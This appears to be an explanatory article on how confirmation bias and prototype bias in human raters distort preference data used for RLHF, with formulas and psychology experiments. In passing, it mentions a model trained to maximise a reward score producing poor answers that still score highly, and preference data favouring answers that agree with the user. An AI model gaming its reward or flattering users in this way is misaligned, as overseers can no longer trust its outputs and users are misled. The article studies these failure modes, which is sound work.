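# Confirmation bias and prototype bias in human judgement of explanations, and their effect on labelled data for language models

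## How people's ratings become training data

Companies train language models partly on human opinion. They show people a model's answers, ask which ones are good, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people approved. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It suits tasks such as explanation, where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. But it uses approval as a measure of quality, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

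Two biases can lead them to do so. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or recall evidence in favour of what one already believes. Prototype bias is the tendency to favour an answer, correct or not, because it resembles the usual answer to that kind of question.

To see the difference between them, suppose someone asks a model why an aeroplane's wing produces lift, and it gives two explanations. According to the first, the wing's upper surface is longer than its lower one, so the air passing over the top must travel faster to meet the air from below at the rear edge. Faster air has lower pressure, and the difference in pressure lifts the wing. NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* describes this "equal transit time" theory as one of the most widely circulated incorrect explanations of lift. The two streams of air don't have to meet, and the air going over the top actually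 reaches the rear edge first. A paper aeroplane flies even though the upper and lower surfaces of its flat wing are the same length. The theory also predicts much less lift than engineers measure. But it is partly true, since the air above the wing does move faster and has lower pressure, which is why NASA calls the theory "very appealing".

The second explanation is that the wing turns the oncoming air downward. NASA defines lift as the force that comes from turning a moving fluid, and both surfaces of the wing turn the air. NASA cites Newton's third law to explain why turning the air downward produces an upward force on the wing. This explanation is correct but less familiar to many readers.

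Two raters may both choose the first explanation, which is wrong, for different reasons. One learned the equal transit story at school and believes it, so he prefers the explanation that agrees with it (confirmation bias). The other has no opinion about wings and prefers the same explanation because it sounds like what people usually read on the subject (prototype bias).

### What a rater sees and does

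In the most common task, the rater chooses between two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces the screen that the AI company Anthropic used in its early work on its model Claude. A worker converses with the model, receives two possible replies, and marks which is better on an eight-point scale, with a strong preference for one reply at each end. The worker can't mark a tie because the scale has no midpoint, but some other scales have five points and allow one. Anthropic then reduced each rating to a record of which reply the worker preferred. Users do similar work when a chat service asks them to pick between two replies.

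Each record in the resulting preference data contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the rater found that answer better than the other one. Lambert points out that both answers may be correct, or both wrong, and training can still proceed. If the rater picks the equal transit story, the record shows that choice but usually not the reason for it.

A rater may instead score a single answer. On one typical scale, a 5 means the answer is correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful. This scale combines correctness and clarity in one number, so a rater who believes the equal transit story has no reason to withhold a 5. Many services use a cruder scale of thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers can turn scores into preference data by pairing the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one.

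In the third task, raters write or assess explanations. A rater may label a claim, for instance as "true" or "false", and write a sentence or two saying why, or may mark which parts of an existing explanation are correct. Training for mathematical reasoning uses a strict form of marking, in which raters give each step of a solution +1 for correct, 0 for neutral or −1 for incorrect. In the wing example, a rater would separately mark the claim that the two streams of air must meet, which is false, and the claim that faster air has lower pressure, which is true in this setting. This format makes the rater consider the faulty step separately, but the rater still has to know that it is faulty.

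### From the base model to the trained model

A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Everything developers do to the base model after this initial training is called post-training.

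Developers first show the model example answers to imitate. In this stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns by predicting text, but the text now consists of questions with good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples by Lambert's account. After SFT, the model can answer questions, and raters can compare its answers. Developers prefer to collect comparisons of answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently and comparisons of another model's answers transfer less well.

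Next comes the reward model. Developers take a language model, usually the one they have just fine-tuned, and alter it so that it gives out a single number for any prompt and answer. They fit that number to the preference data by means of a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

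The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the whole dataset. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 33,000 prompts.

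The reward model then takes the raters' place. The language model answers a fresh set of prompts (some 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

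Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model it started from. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The penalty is needed because the score is only a proxy for what people want, and a model trained to maximise the score alone can end up producing poor answers that score highly.

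Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. For the best solution to the penalised problem above, an answer's reward equals $\beta \log \left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The log term depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began. DPO uses this term in place of $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula. In effect, it widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, each measured against the reference model. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model, though an implicit one. Faults in the labels therefore reach the language model by this route too.

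### Adding a bias to the formula

The Bradley-Terry formula takes for granted that choices reflect the quality of the answers, give or take some randomness. To represent a rater who is also drawn to the familiar, let $r$ stand for true quality and add a term $b$, the bonus that the familiar answer B receives for reasons unrelated to its quality:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - b).$$

Suppose A is the correct explanation of how a wing produces lift, B is the equal transit story, and A is truly better by 0.5 (the numbers here are invented). Without any bias, raters choose A in about 62% of comparisons. If familiarity gives B a bonus of 1.0, the difference becomes 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and raters choose A only about 38% of the time. The bonus could come from prior belief or from resemblance to the usual answer, and the formula and the recorded choices would be the same either way.

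Hiring more raters makes labels more reliable when errors are random, but can make them less reliable when the raters share a bias. A rater who is tired, misreads a line or clicks the wrong button makes a random error, which is as likely to favour one answer as the other. Suppose that 101 people compare the two explanations independently and the majority decides. With no bias, each person has a 62% chance of choosing the correct explanation, and the majority is right about 99% of the time. The shared bonus of 1.0 lowers each person's chance to 38%, and the majority is then right less than 1% of the time.

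The bias damages the combined ratings because the raters lean the same way. Even a modest bias won't cancel out if everybody shares it, though strong individual biases can if they differ. For example, if half the raters gave the familiar answer a bonus of 1.0 and the other half penalised it by the same amount, the correct answer would still win about 60% of comparisons, and the majority of a large enough panel would pick it.

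Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual formal model, in which a piece of feedback depends on the person, the example and random noise. They warn that this model is too simple because raters' mistakes can be correlated. For example, when the task is to pick text that satisfies certain constraints, raters may come to prefer evasive answers with little content. The paper also lists cognitive biases and common misconceptions among the things that affect label quality, and the equal transit story is clearly a common misconception. The survey shows that shared error is a reasonable concern, but it does not estimate how large $b$ is for any real group of raters, and the value of 1.0 used above is not such an estimate.

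### Where human ratings are still in use

Much of today's post-training does not use human raters. For mathematics and programming, developers can base the reward on a program that compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the code against a set of tests. Most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, used rewards of this kind. According to Lambert, the last stage of its training combined reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. No such check exists for an explanation of lift, so a program cannot test the equal transit story in the way it tests code.

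For answers of this sort, the main substitute for a human judge is another language model. Developers use one in large part because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, and use the resulting marks as a reward. A rubric for the wing question could penalise any claim that the two streams of air must meet at the rear edge, if the rubric's writer knows that the claim is false. Some developers skip judging altogether. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly published models from 2025, the developers took the "chosen" answers from a large model and the "rejected" ones from a much smaller model, assuming that the larger one writes better.

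Developers still use human ratings, though. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are trained on both human preference data and AI feedback, and Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. These laboratories have not disclosed how much of it they use in their latest models. As of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data were collected, so outsiders can seldom examine the ratings used to train a model.

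Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between the two sources is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback is low-noise and high-bias. This is somewhat plausible, because a single judge model applies the same preferences in every comparison, while preferences vary across a crowd of people. But it is a practitioner's rule, not a measurement, and it is slightly at odds with his own warning that preference data are prone to subtle biases, such as favouring long answers and answers that agree with the user. "Low-bias" can only mean less biased than a machine judge. If most raters were taught the same wrong diagram of a wing at school, human data may be both noisy and biased.

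## How prior belief changes the judgement of an explanation

A rater's prior belief can affect his judgement when he looks for evidence, when he examines it, and when he later recalls it. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the experiments, uses the term for all three effects. He distinguishes the bias from a lawyer's deliberate selection of evidence for one side, because people with confirmation bias usually don't notice that they are being selective. They also show it on questions where they have nothing to gain from either answer, which is the position of most raters.

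### Looking for evidence

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down more sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set obeyed it. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. His rule was that the numbers must increase.

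Most students thought of a narrower rule and tried sets that fitted it. One tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, heard "yes" every time, and announced that the rule was to keep adding two. Each of her sets also obeyed Wason's broader rule, so none could have shown her the mistake. The set 1-2-10 would have shown it, because Wason would have said "yes" even though the numbers don't go up in twos.

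Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, while the 22 who first announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. The six had also tried more sets that conflicted with their own ideas, with an average ratio of conflicting to fitting sets of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others. Some students kept a rule even after Wason had rejected it. One was told that the numbers did not have to rise in regular steps, and immediately announced the same rule again in longer wording.

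*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) attributes the students' choice of tests to a "positive test strategy" rather than a desire to be right and avoid bad news. People using this strategy check cases where they expect the answer to be yes. It fails in Wason's task because the student's rule lies entirely inside the true one, so every positive test gets a yes. If the student's rule were too broad, only positive tests could show that it was wrong.

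Klayman and Ha also work out which kind of test is more likely to reveal a mistake. Let $p$ be the share of all cases that really have the property in question, and suppose the hypothesis picks out a share of the same size. Let $z^+$ be the chance that a case the hypothesis picks out lacks the property, and $z^-$ the chance that a case it leaves out has it. Then

$$z^+ = \frac{1-p}{p}\, z^-.$$

If the property is rare, $z^+$ is much larger. Suppose a disease affects 100 people in 10,000, and a hypothesis names 100 people as ill, of whom 50 really are. A doctor who examines the people named finds an error half the time, while examining the other 9,900 turns up one of the 50 missed patients only about once in 198 examinations. Positive tests are therefore an efficient way to find out that a hypothesis about a rare property is wrong.

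The strategy misleads people about wings. Someone who believes the equal transit story may check it by asking whether wings with a longer upper surface produce lift. They do, however many he considers. The useful test is a wing without that feature, such as the flat wing of a paper aeroplane, which also produces lift. He can miss this test even if he has no wish to protect his belief.

### Examining the evidence

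Raters usually have the material in front of them, so bias in interpreting evidence matters more for their work than bias in searching for it. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment from 151 Stanford undergraduates and showed them the same evidence. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students first saw only a study's result, then read about its method and criticisms of it, and rated the study on a scale from −8 to 8. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a difference between the methods can't explain the ratings.

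Supporters of capital punishment rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, giving 1.5 to the one that found a deterrent effect and −1.6 to the other. Opponents rated the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint these results in the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

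The students also reported how far each study had changed their view of capital punishment. After the first card, both groups said they had moved towards the result they had just read, even when it was unwelcome (supporters by 0.7 points and opponents by 0.4). After reading the method and the criticisms, both groups said that the unwelcome study had strengthened their original view. The extra detail apparently gave them grounds for dismissing a result that they had at first taken into account. This suggests that longer explanations may not make raters more careful.

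Lord and his colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, but this conclusion has held up less well. Their students had estimated their own change of opinion. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions measured before and after the evidence has found such polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and polarisation in the changes of opinion that people reported on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation occurs after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

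Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and got very similar ratings. Supporters rated the study that agreed with their view 3.2 points better conducted than the one that didn't, and for opponents the gap was 2.8 points. But the original experiment had no control group, so nobody could tell how the evidence itself had affected people's beliefs. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence on each side, beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence. Each study against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and each study in favour raised liberals' belief by about 0.3 points.

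People can rate a study poorly and still learn from it, but preference data contain only the rating. For example, a rater may become slightly less sure of the equal transit theory after reading the correct explanation of lift, yet still give that explanation a low rating.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Psychologists have studied this second step most closely with syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable.

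Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, combined valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. They told student participants to assume the information was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage who said "yes" in each of three experiments. The examples in it are slightly reworded.

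| Type of argument | Example | First (24 people) | Second (64) | Third (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
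| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Most people wrongly accept the invalid argument with the believable conclusion. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because they would also hold in a world where the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. In the first experiment, people accepted this argument as often as the valid argument with the same conclusion. Validity made more difference when the conclusion was unbelievable, though about half of the participants still rejected a valid argument.

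The equal transit story resembles an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. It uses faulty reasoning to reach something everybody knows, that wings produce lift. A reader who starts from that fact has little reason to check whether the streams of air above and below the wing really have to meet.

Evans and colleagues also recorded what people said about their reasoning. In the second experiment, 29 of the 48 people who gave explanations accepted the valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion. Of those 29, 24 mentioned both premises, but only one of the 19 who rejected the argument did. In the third experiment, each participant judged two such arguments, built slightly differently. Accepting one hardly predicted accepting the other, so people did not divide into two fixed types. The order in which people consider the premises and conclusion also seems to matter. *Belief Bias,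 Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* reports that belief had mainly influenced people who referred to the conclusion first, and that those who began with the premises reasoned better.

There are two main explanations of why logic counts for more when the conclusion is unbelievable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call them "selective scrutiny" and "misinterpreted necessity" in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Under selective scrutiny, people accept a conclusion they believe and check the logic only when they don't believe it. Under misinterpreted necessity, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and think they may go by belief when the premises leave the matter open. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Stupple and Ball, 2008) found more belief bias on complex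 problems. Selective scrutiny doesn't easily explain this result, because people who accept a believable conclusion without checking the logic shouldn't be affected by how complex the logic is.

People rely more on prior belief when they have to answer quickly. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005), in *Rapid responding increases belief bias*, compared people who had to answer within ten seconds with people who could take their time. The time limit increased the influence of belief and reduced the influence of logic. Conflict between logic and belief takes effort to handle even without a time limit. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, tested 157 people and found them slower and less accurate when the two disagreed.

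### Worse reasoning, or a lower bar?

These results don't show whether belief makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones or just more willing to say "valid". In the third experiment of Evans and colleagues, the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments differed by 24 percentage points when the conclusion was believable and by 47 when it was not. People seemed to reason better about conclusions they didn't believe.

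Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the belief bias effect with ROCs*, objected to measuring accuracy by the gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments. Suppose a person calls an argument "valid" when it seems stronger than some cut-off. The perceived strengths of invalid arguments follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of valid arguments follow one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a lenient cut-off of −0.5, the person accepts 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones, a gap of 24 points. With a strict cut-off of 1.0, the rates are 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points. The gap changes even though the person's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones stays the same.

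A change of cut-off could even produce the 1983 figures. Two cut-offs are enough to reproduce all four percentages from the third experiment if perceived strength varies about 1.6 times as much among valid arguments as among invalid ones, but not if it varies equally in both groups. This is weak evidence, because four percentages are too few to test a model this flexible. Dube and his colleagues therefore asked people how confident they were in each answer, which gives acceptance rates at several cut-offs instead of one. They concluded that belief moved the cut-off but did not change accuracy.

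Klauer and Kellen (2011) replied that the pattern of confidence ratings depends partly on how people use the rating scale, so a rival model could fit it too. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013) then found that believability did affect accuracy on complex syllogisms, but the effect disappeared under time pressure and among people of lower cognitive ability. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), however, favoured a shifted cut-off as the explanation. The dispute is unresolved, and the answer may well depend on how hard the problem is.

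This distinction matters for the biased Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability of choosing A depends on $r_A - r_B - b$. A shifted cut-off corresponds to the bonus $b$. The rater still perceives the difference in quality, and anyone who knew $b$ could correct for it. If belief damages the reasoning, the rater perceives a smaller difference $r_A - r_B$, and subtracting a constant won't restore it. A bonus for a believable conclusion would cancel out when both answers reach the same conclusion, as the two explanations of lift do. One of them gains an advantage only if the rater believes a claim specific to it, such as that the two streams of air meet.

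### What people remember

Fewer studies cover the third step, memory. Nickerson describes work by Deanna Kuhn (1989), who gave children and young adults evidence that conflicted with theories they favoured and later asked them to recall both. They tended to remember the evidence as fitting the theory better than it had, some because they misremembered the evidence and others because they misremembered their own theory.

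People also recall more reasons for their own side of a controversial issue than for the other. They can give opposing reasons when asked, so they do know some. Nickerson notes that people may remember the reasons that suit their opinion, or may hold the opinion because those are the reasons they can remember.

A belief can also outlast the evidence for it. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues in 1975, which Nickerson recounts, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Whatever they answered, the experimenters told some of them that they were doing very well and others that they were doing badly, then later explained that the scores had been fixed. People given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores rated theirs. While they believed the scores, they may have remembered other evidence that supported them, and still relied on it afterwards.

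Someone comparing two answers on a screen can reread the answers but has to recall what they know about the subject. If they believe the equal transit explanation of lift, they will probably recall the diagram that illustrates it more easily than the paper aeroplane that refutes it.

### When it is rational to rely on a prior

There is a respectable defence of people who resist new evidence. If someone has good grounds for a belief, a single contrary result shouldn't overturn it. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

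$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the evidence. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how much more probable the evidence is if $H$ is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives $H$ a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if $H$ is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 4/3 to 1, a probability of 0.57. It is not a mistake for him to still think that $H$ is more likely true than not.

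A second reader has the same prior but treats the evidence as only 1.5 to 1 against $H$. His odds fall to 2.67 to 1, a probability of 0.73. He is biased, but both readers have become less confident in $H$ and still favour it, so they would give the same answer if asked only which side they were on.

To tell them apart, an experimenter has to measure each reader's belief before and after. Dividing the odds before by the odds after shows how much weight the reader gave the evidence. Here, 4 divided by 1.33 is 3, and 4 divided by 2.67 is 1.5. The experimenter also needs a measure of the evidence's actual strength that is independent of the reader's opinion, which is hard to get for capital punishment but easy for coloured beads drawn from a bag. Nickerson reports experiments in which a draw was equally likely under both hypotheses about the bag, so the likelihood ratio was exactly 1. People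 still became more confident in the hypothesis they were working with, which no prior belief can justify.

According to Nickerson, one common cause of confirmation bias is that people ask how well the evidence fits their own hypothesis and forget to ask how well it fits the alternative. For example, a rater may believe the equal transit explanation of lift, in which air going over a wing speeds up to reach the back edge at the same time as the air going under it. On learning that air does move faster over the top, the rater may take this as support for the explanation. But air also moves faster over the top if the wing produces lift by turning air downward, so the fact does little to decide between them.

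The defence also applies to the quality ratings in the capital punishment experiment, where giving higher ratings to studies one agrees with is not proof of bias. If a reader isn't sure whether a study is any good, a surprising result is some reason to doubt it. Suppose he thinks a study is equally likely to be sound, giving the right answer 90% of the time, or worthless, giving it 50% of the time. If he is 80% confident in his own view, he should put the chance that the study is sound at 60% if it agrees with him and 34% if it disagrees.

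Even so, he has to change his mind by the right amount. On these numbers, a contrary result is 2.33 times as likely if his belief is false (0.7 against 0.3), so his confidence should drop from 0.80 to 0.63. If he first marks the study down to 34% because he dislikes the result, and then uses this lower figure to decide how much the result should count, he ends at about 0.70 because he has used his prior twice. Two such studies with opposite results should cancel and leave him where he began. A fair test therefore needs evidence in both directions, and a control group that sees none, to show what would have happened anyway.

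The defence doesn't cover the syllogisms, because Evans and colleagues had told people to take the premises as true and judge only whether the conclusion followed, which doesn't depend on how likely the conclusion is in the real world. It also doesn't help the people who train a model on the ratings. A rater who learned the equal transit story from a teacher he had good reason to trust may be rational in preferring it, but his label will still be wrong.

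### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a simple remedy in *Considering the opposite*. They again gave people evidence on capital punishment. They asked some to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more than the first.

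A second experiment looked at how people search for evidence. Participants had to find out whether someone had a certain personality, a task in which people tend to choose questions that fit the description they have been given. Here too, prompting them to think of the opposite personality worked better than asking them to be fair. This makes sense if people already believe they are being fair, since the instruction to consider the opposite still gives them something specific to do.

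Later work supports the idea, within limits. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price that was too high or too low. Experts who first had to say why the suggestion might be wrong were less influenced by it. But people can overdo the exercise. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the outcome all along. They asked people to list ways events could have turned out differently. Asking for many made the bias worse, apparently because people found the list hard to complete and took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable.

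In the studies that Nickerson reviews, giving reasons against one's own answer sometimes reduced overconfidence but generally didn't remove it, and few people gave such reasons unless asked. A rater also needs to know enough to think of a reason. Someone who has only heard the equal transit explanation of lift can sincerely ask why it might be wrong and still not think of an objection.

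## How resemblance to a typical answer replaces the question of correctness

A rater with no opinion about wings may still prefer the equal transit story because it sounds like the usual explanation of lift. Psychologists have no settled name for this tendency. "Prototype bias" is a convenient label, and Kahneman (2002) uses a similar term in his Nobel lecture, which describes a family of "prototype heuristics". Most of the research, however, uses the terms representativeness, typicality and familiarity, which don't mean quite the same thing. Representativeness is a judgement of how closely something resembles the typical member of its class. Typicality in psychology is how good an example of its class something is, but in language model research it is how probable a text is under a base model. Familiarity comes from having met something before.

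### Good and poor examples

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat membership of everyday categories as a matter of degree. A robin and a penguin are both birds, but people rate the robin as a much better example, and they agree closely with each other in these ratings. They also judge that a robin is a bird more quickly and confidently. People seem to compare each new case with a mental summary of the category, called a prototype.

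In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) had students list the attributes of things that other people had already rated for how typical they were of a category. The most typical things shared the most attributes with other members of their category and the fewest with members of other categories. How often people encounter something also affects how typical it seems, but less. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* points out that someone may see rugs and tables every day, yet a table is much more typical furniture than a rug.

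An explanation can therefore seem typical even to a reader who has never seen it before, as long as it has the features that typical explanations share. For lift, these probably include a curved wing, fast air above it and a difference in pressure.

What looks typical is usually common, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983) give exceptions in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They asked one group of students whether divorcing more than four times or voting Democratic was more representative of a Hollywood actress, and 65% chose the divorces. In another group, 83% said more actresses voted Democratic. Repeated divorce belongs to the stereotype because people think it distinguishes actresses from other women, even though they know few actresses divorce that often.

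### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman had already described representativeness in 1974, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. In one experiment in that article, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Their estimates were almost the same whether the researchers said the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. People judged each sketch by how much it resembled an engineer and neglected how many engineers were in the group.

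The 1983 paper uses a stricter test, in which one answer is wrong whatever weight a person gives to the sketch. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is she more likely to be a bank teller ($T$), or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement ($T$ and $F$)? Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

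$$P(T \text{ and } F) \le P(T).$$

Tversky and Kahneman had 88 undergraduates rank eight statements about Linda by how closely she resembled the typical member of each class. As intended, 85% ranked "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". This is a reasonable way to rank them by resemblance. When other people ranked the same statements by probability, between 85% and 90% also put "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". Doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in statistics did almost as badly as undergraduates who had taken none.

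The researchers next removed the other statements and asked 142 undergraduates to choose between "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller". Again 85% chose the feminist bank teller. The share fell to 56% when people were offered a hypothetical $10 bet on one of the two. When 64 graduate students with statistical training rated the likelihood of both statements on a nine-point scale, 36% rated the feminist bank teller higher, compared with 82% of undergraduates. Statistical training thus helped when people saw only these two statements, but not when the two were part of a longer list.

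In one version of the Linda problem, 58 students read two arguments and chose the more convincing one, which is close to what a rater does. The first argument was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers and some bank tellers aren't feminists. The second was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Only the first argument is valid, but 65% of the students chose the second.

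Knowledge of the subject didn't prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more probable than the untypical symptom alone.

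Adding a cause can make an event seem more likely, just as adding a fitting trait can. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, though the two together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

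The equal transit story gains from a detail of this kind, the false claim that the two streams of air must meet at the rear edge. The claim makes the story more complete, because nothing else in it explains why air on a longer path should move faster.

### Other readings of the question

Some critics think people understand the Linda question differently from the researchers and answer it sensibly. When someone in conversation offers a choice between "a bank teller" and "a bank teller and a feminist", the first seems to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. If people read it that way, the popular answer breaks no rule of probability. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig also pointed to the word "probable", which in ordinary speech can mean "plausible" or "believable". They argued that the answers show how people infer the meaning of a question, not that people can't reason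 about chance.

Frequency questions support this objection. In another problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of students gave a higher one. When the researchers instead described a sample of 100 men and asked "how many", only 25% made this error. The share fell to 11% when students also estimated how many men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting individuals helps people see that one group lies inside the other, while their critics thought that "how many" makes the question less ambiguous.

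Some results are hard to explain as misunderstandings. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the physicians how they had understood a single listed symptom, and 60 had taken it to mean that the patient had at least that symptom. In a dice game played for real money, students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up. 65% chose a longer sequence that contained the whole of a shorter option, because its mix of colours looked more like the die's. Nobody had used the word "probable" in describing the game.

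Payment and discussion reduce the error. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the experiment with mild incentives and found significantly fewer errors than in 1983. When people could consult each other, errors fell sharply, particularly as groups grew from two to three. In a discussion, one person who sees the point can explain it to the others, which a majority vote doesn't allow. Tversky and Kahneman say they built their problems to elicit errors, so the 85% figure is not an estimate of how often people make them in ordinary life.

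The objection about meaning also applies to people who rate explanations. If someone asks what Linda is doing these days, "feminist bank teller" is a more informative guess than "bank teller". One of the students, after accepting that the rule was valid, told the researchers, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A rater told to choose the more helpful answer may likewise prefer a specific answer to a safe one without making a mistake about probability.

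### An easy question in place of a hard one

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, call the underlying process attribute substitution. Someone faced with a hard question responds with the answer to an easier one that comes readily to mind, often without noticing. In the wing example, the hard question is whether the explanation is right, which takes some knowledge of airflow to answer. The easier question is whether it looks like a right explanation, and a reader has an impression of that by the end of the paragraph. The rater then gives a 5 or a 2 based on that impression.

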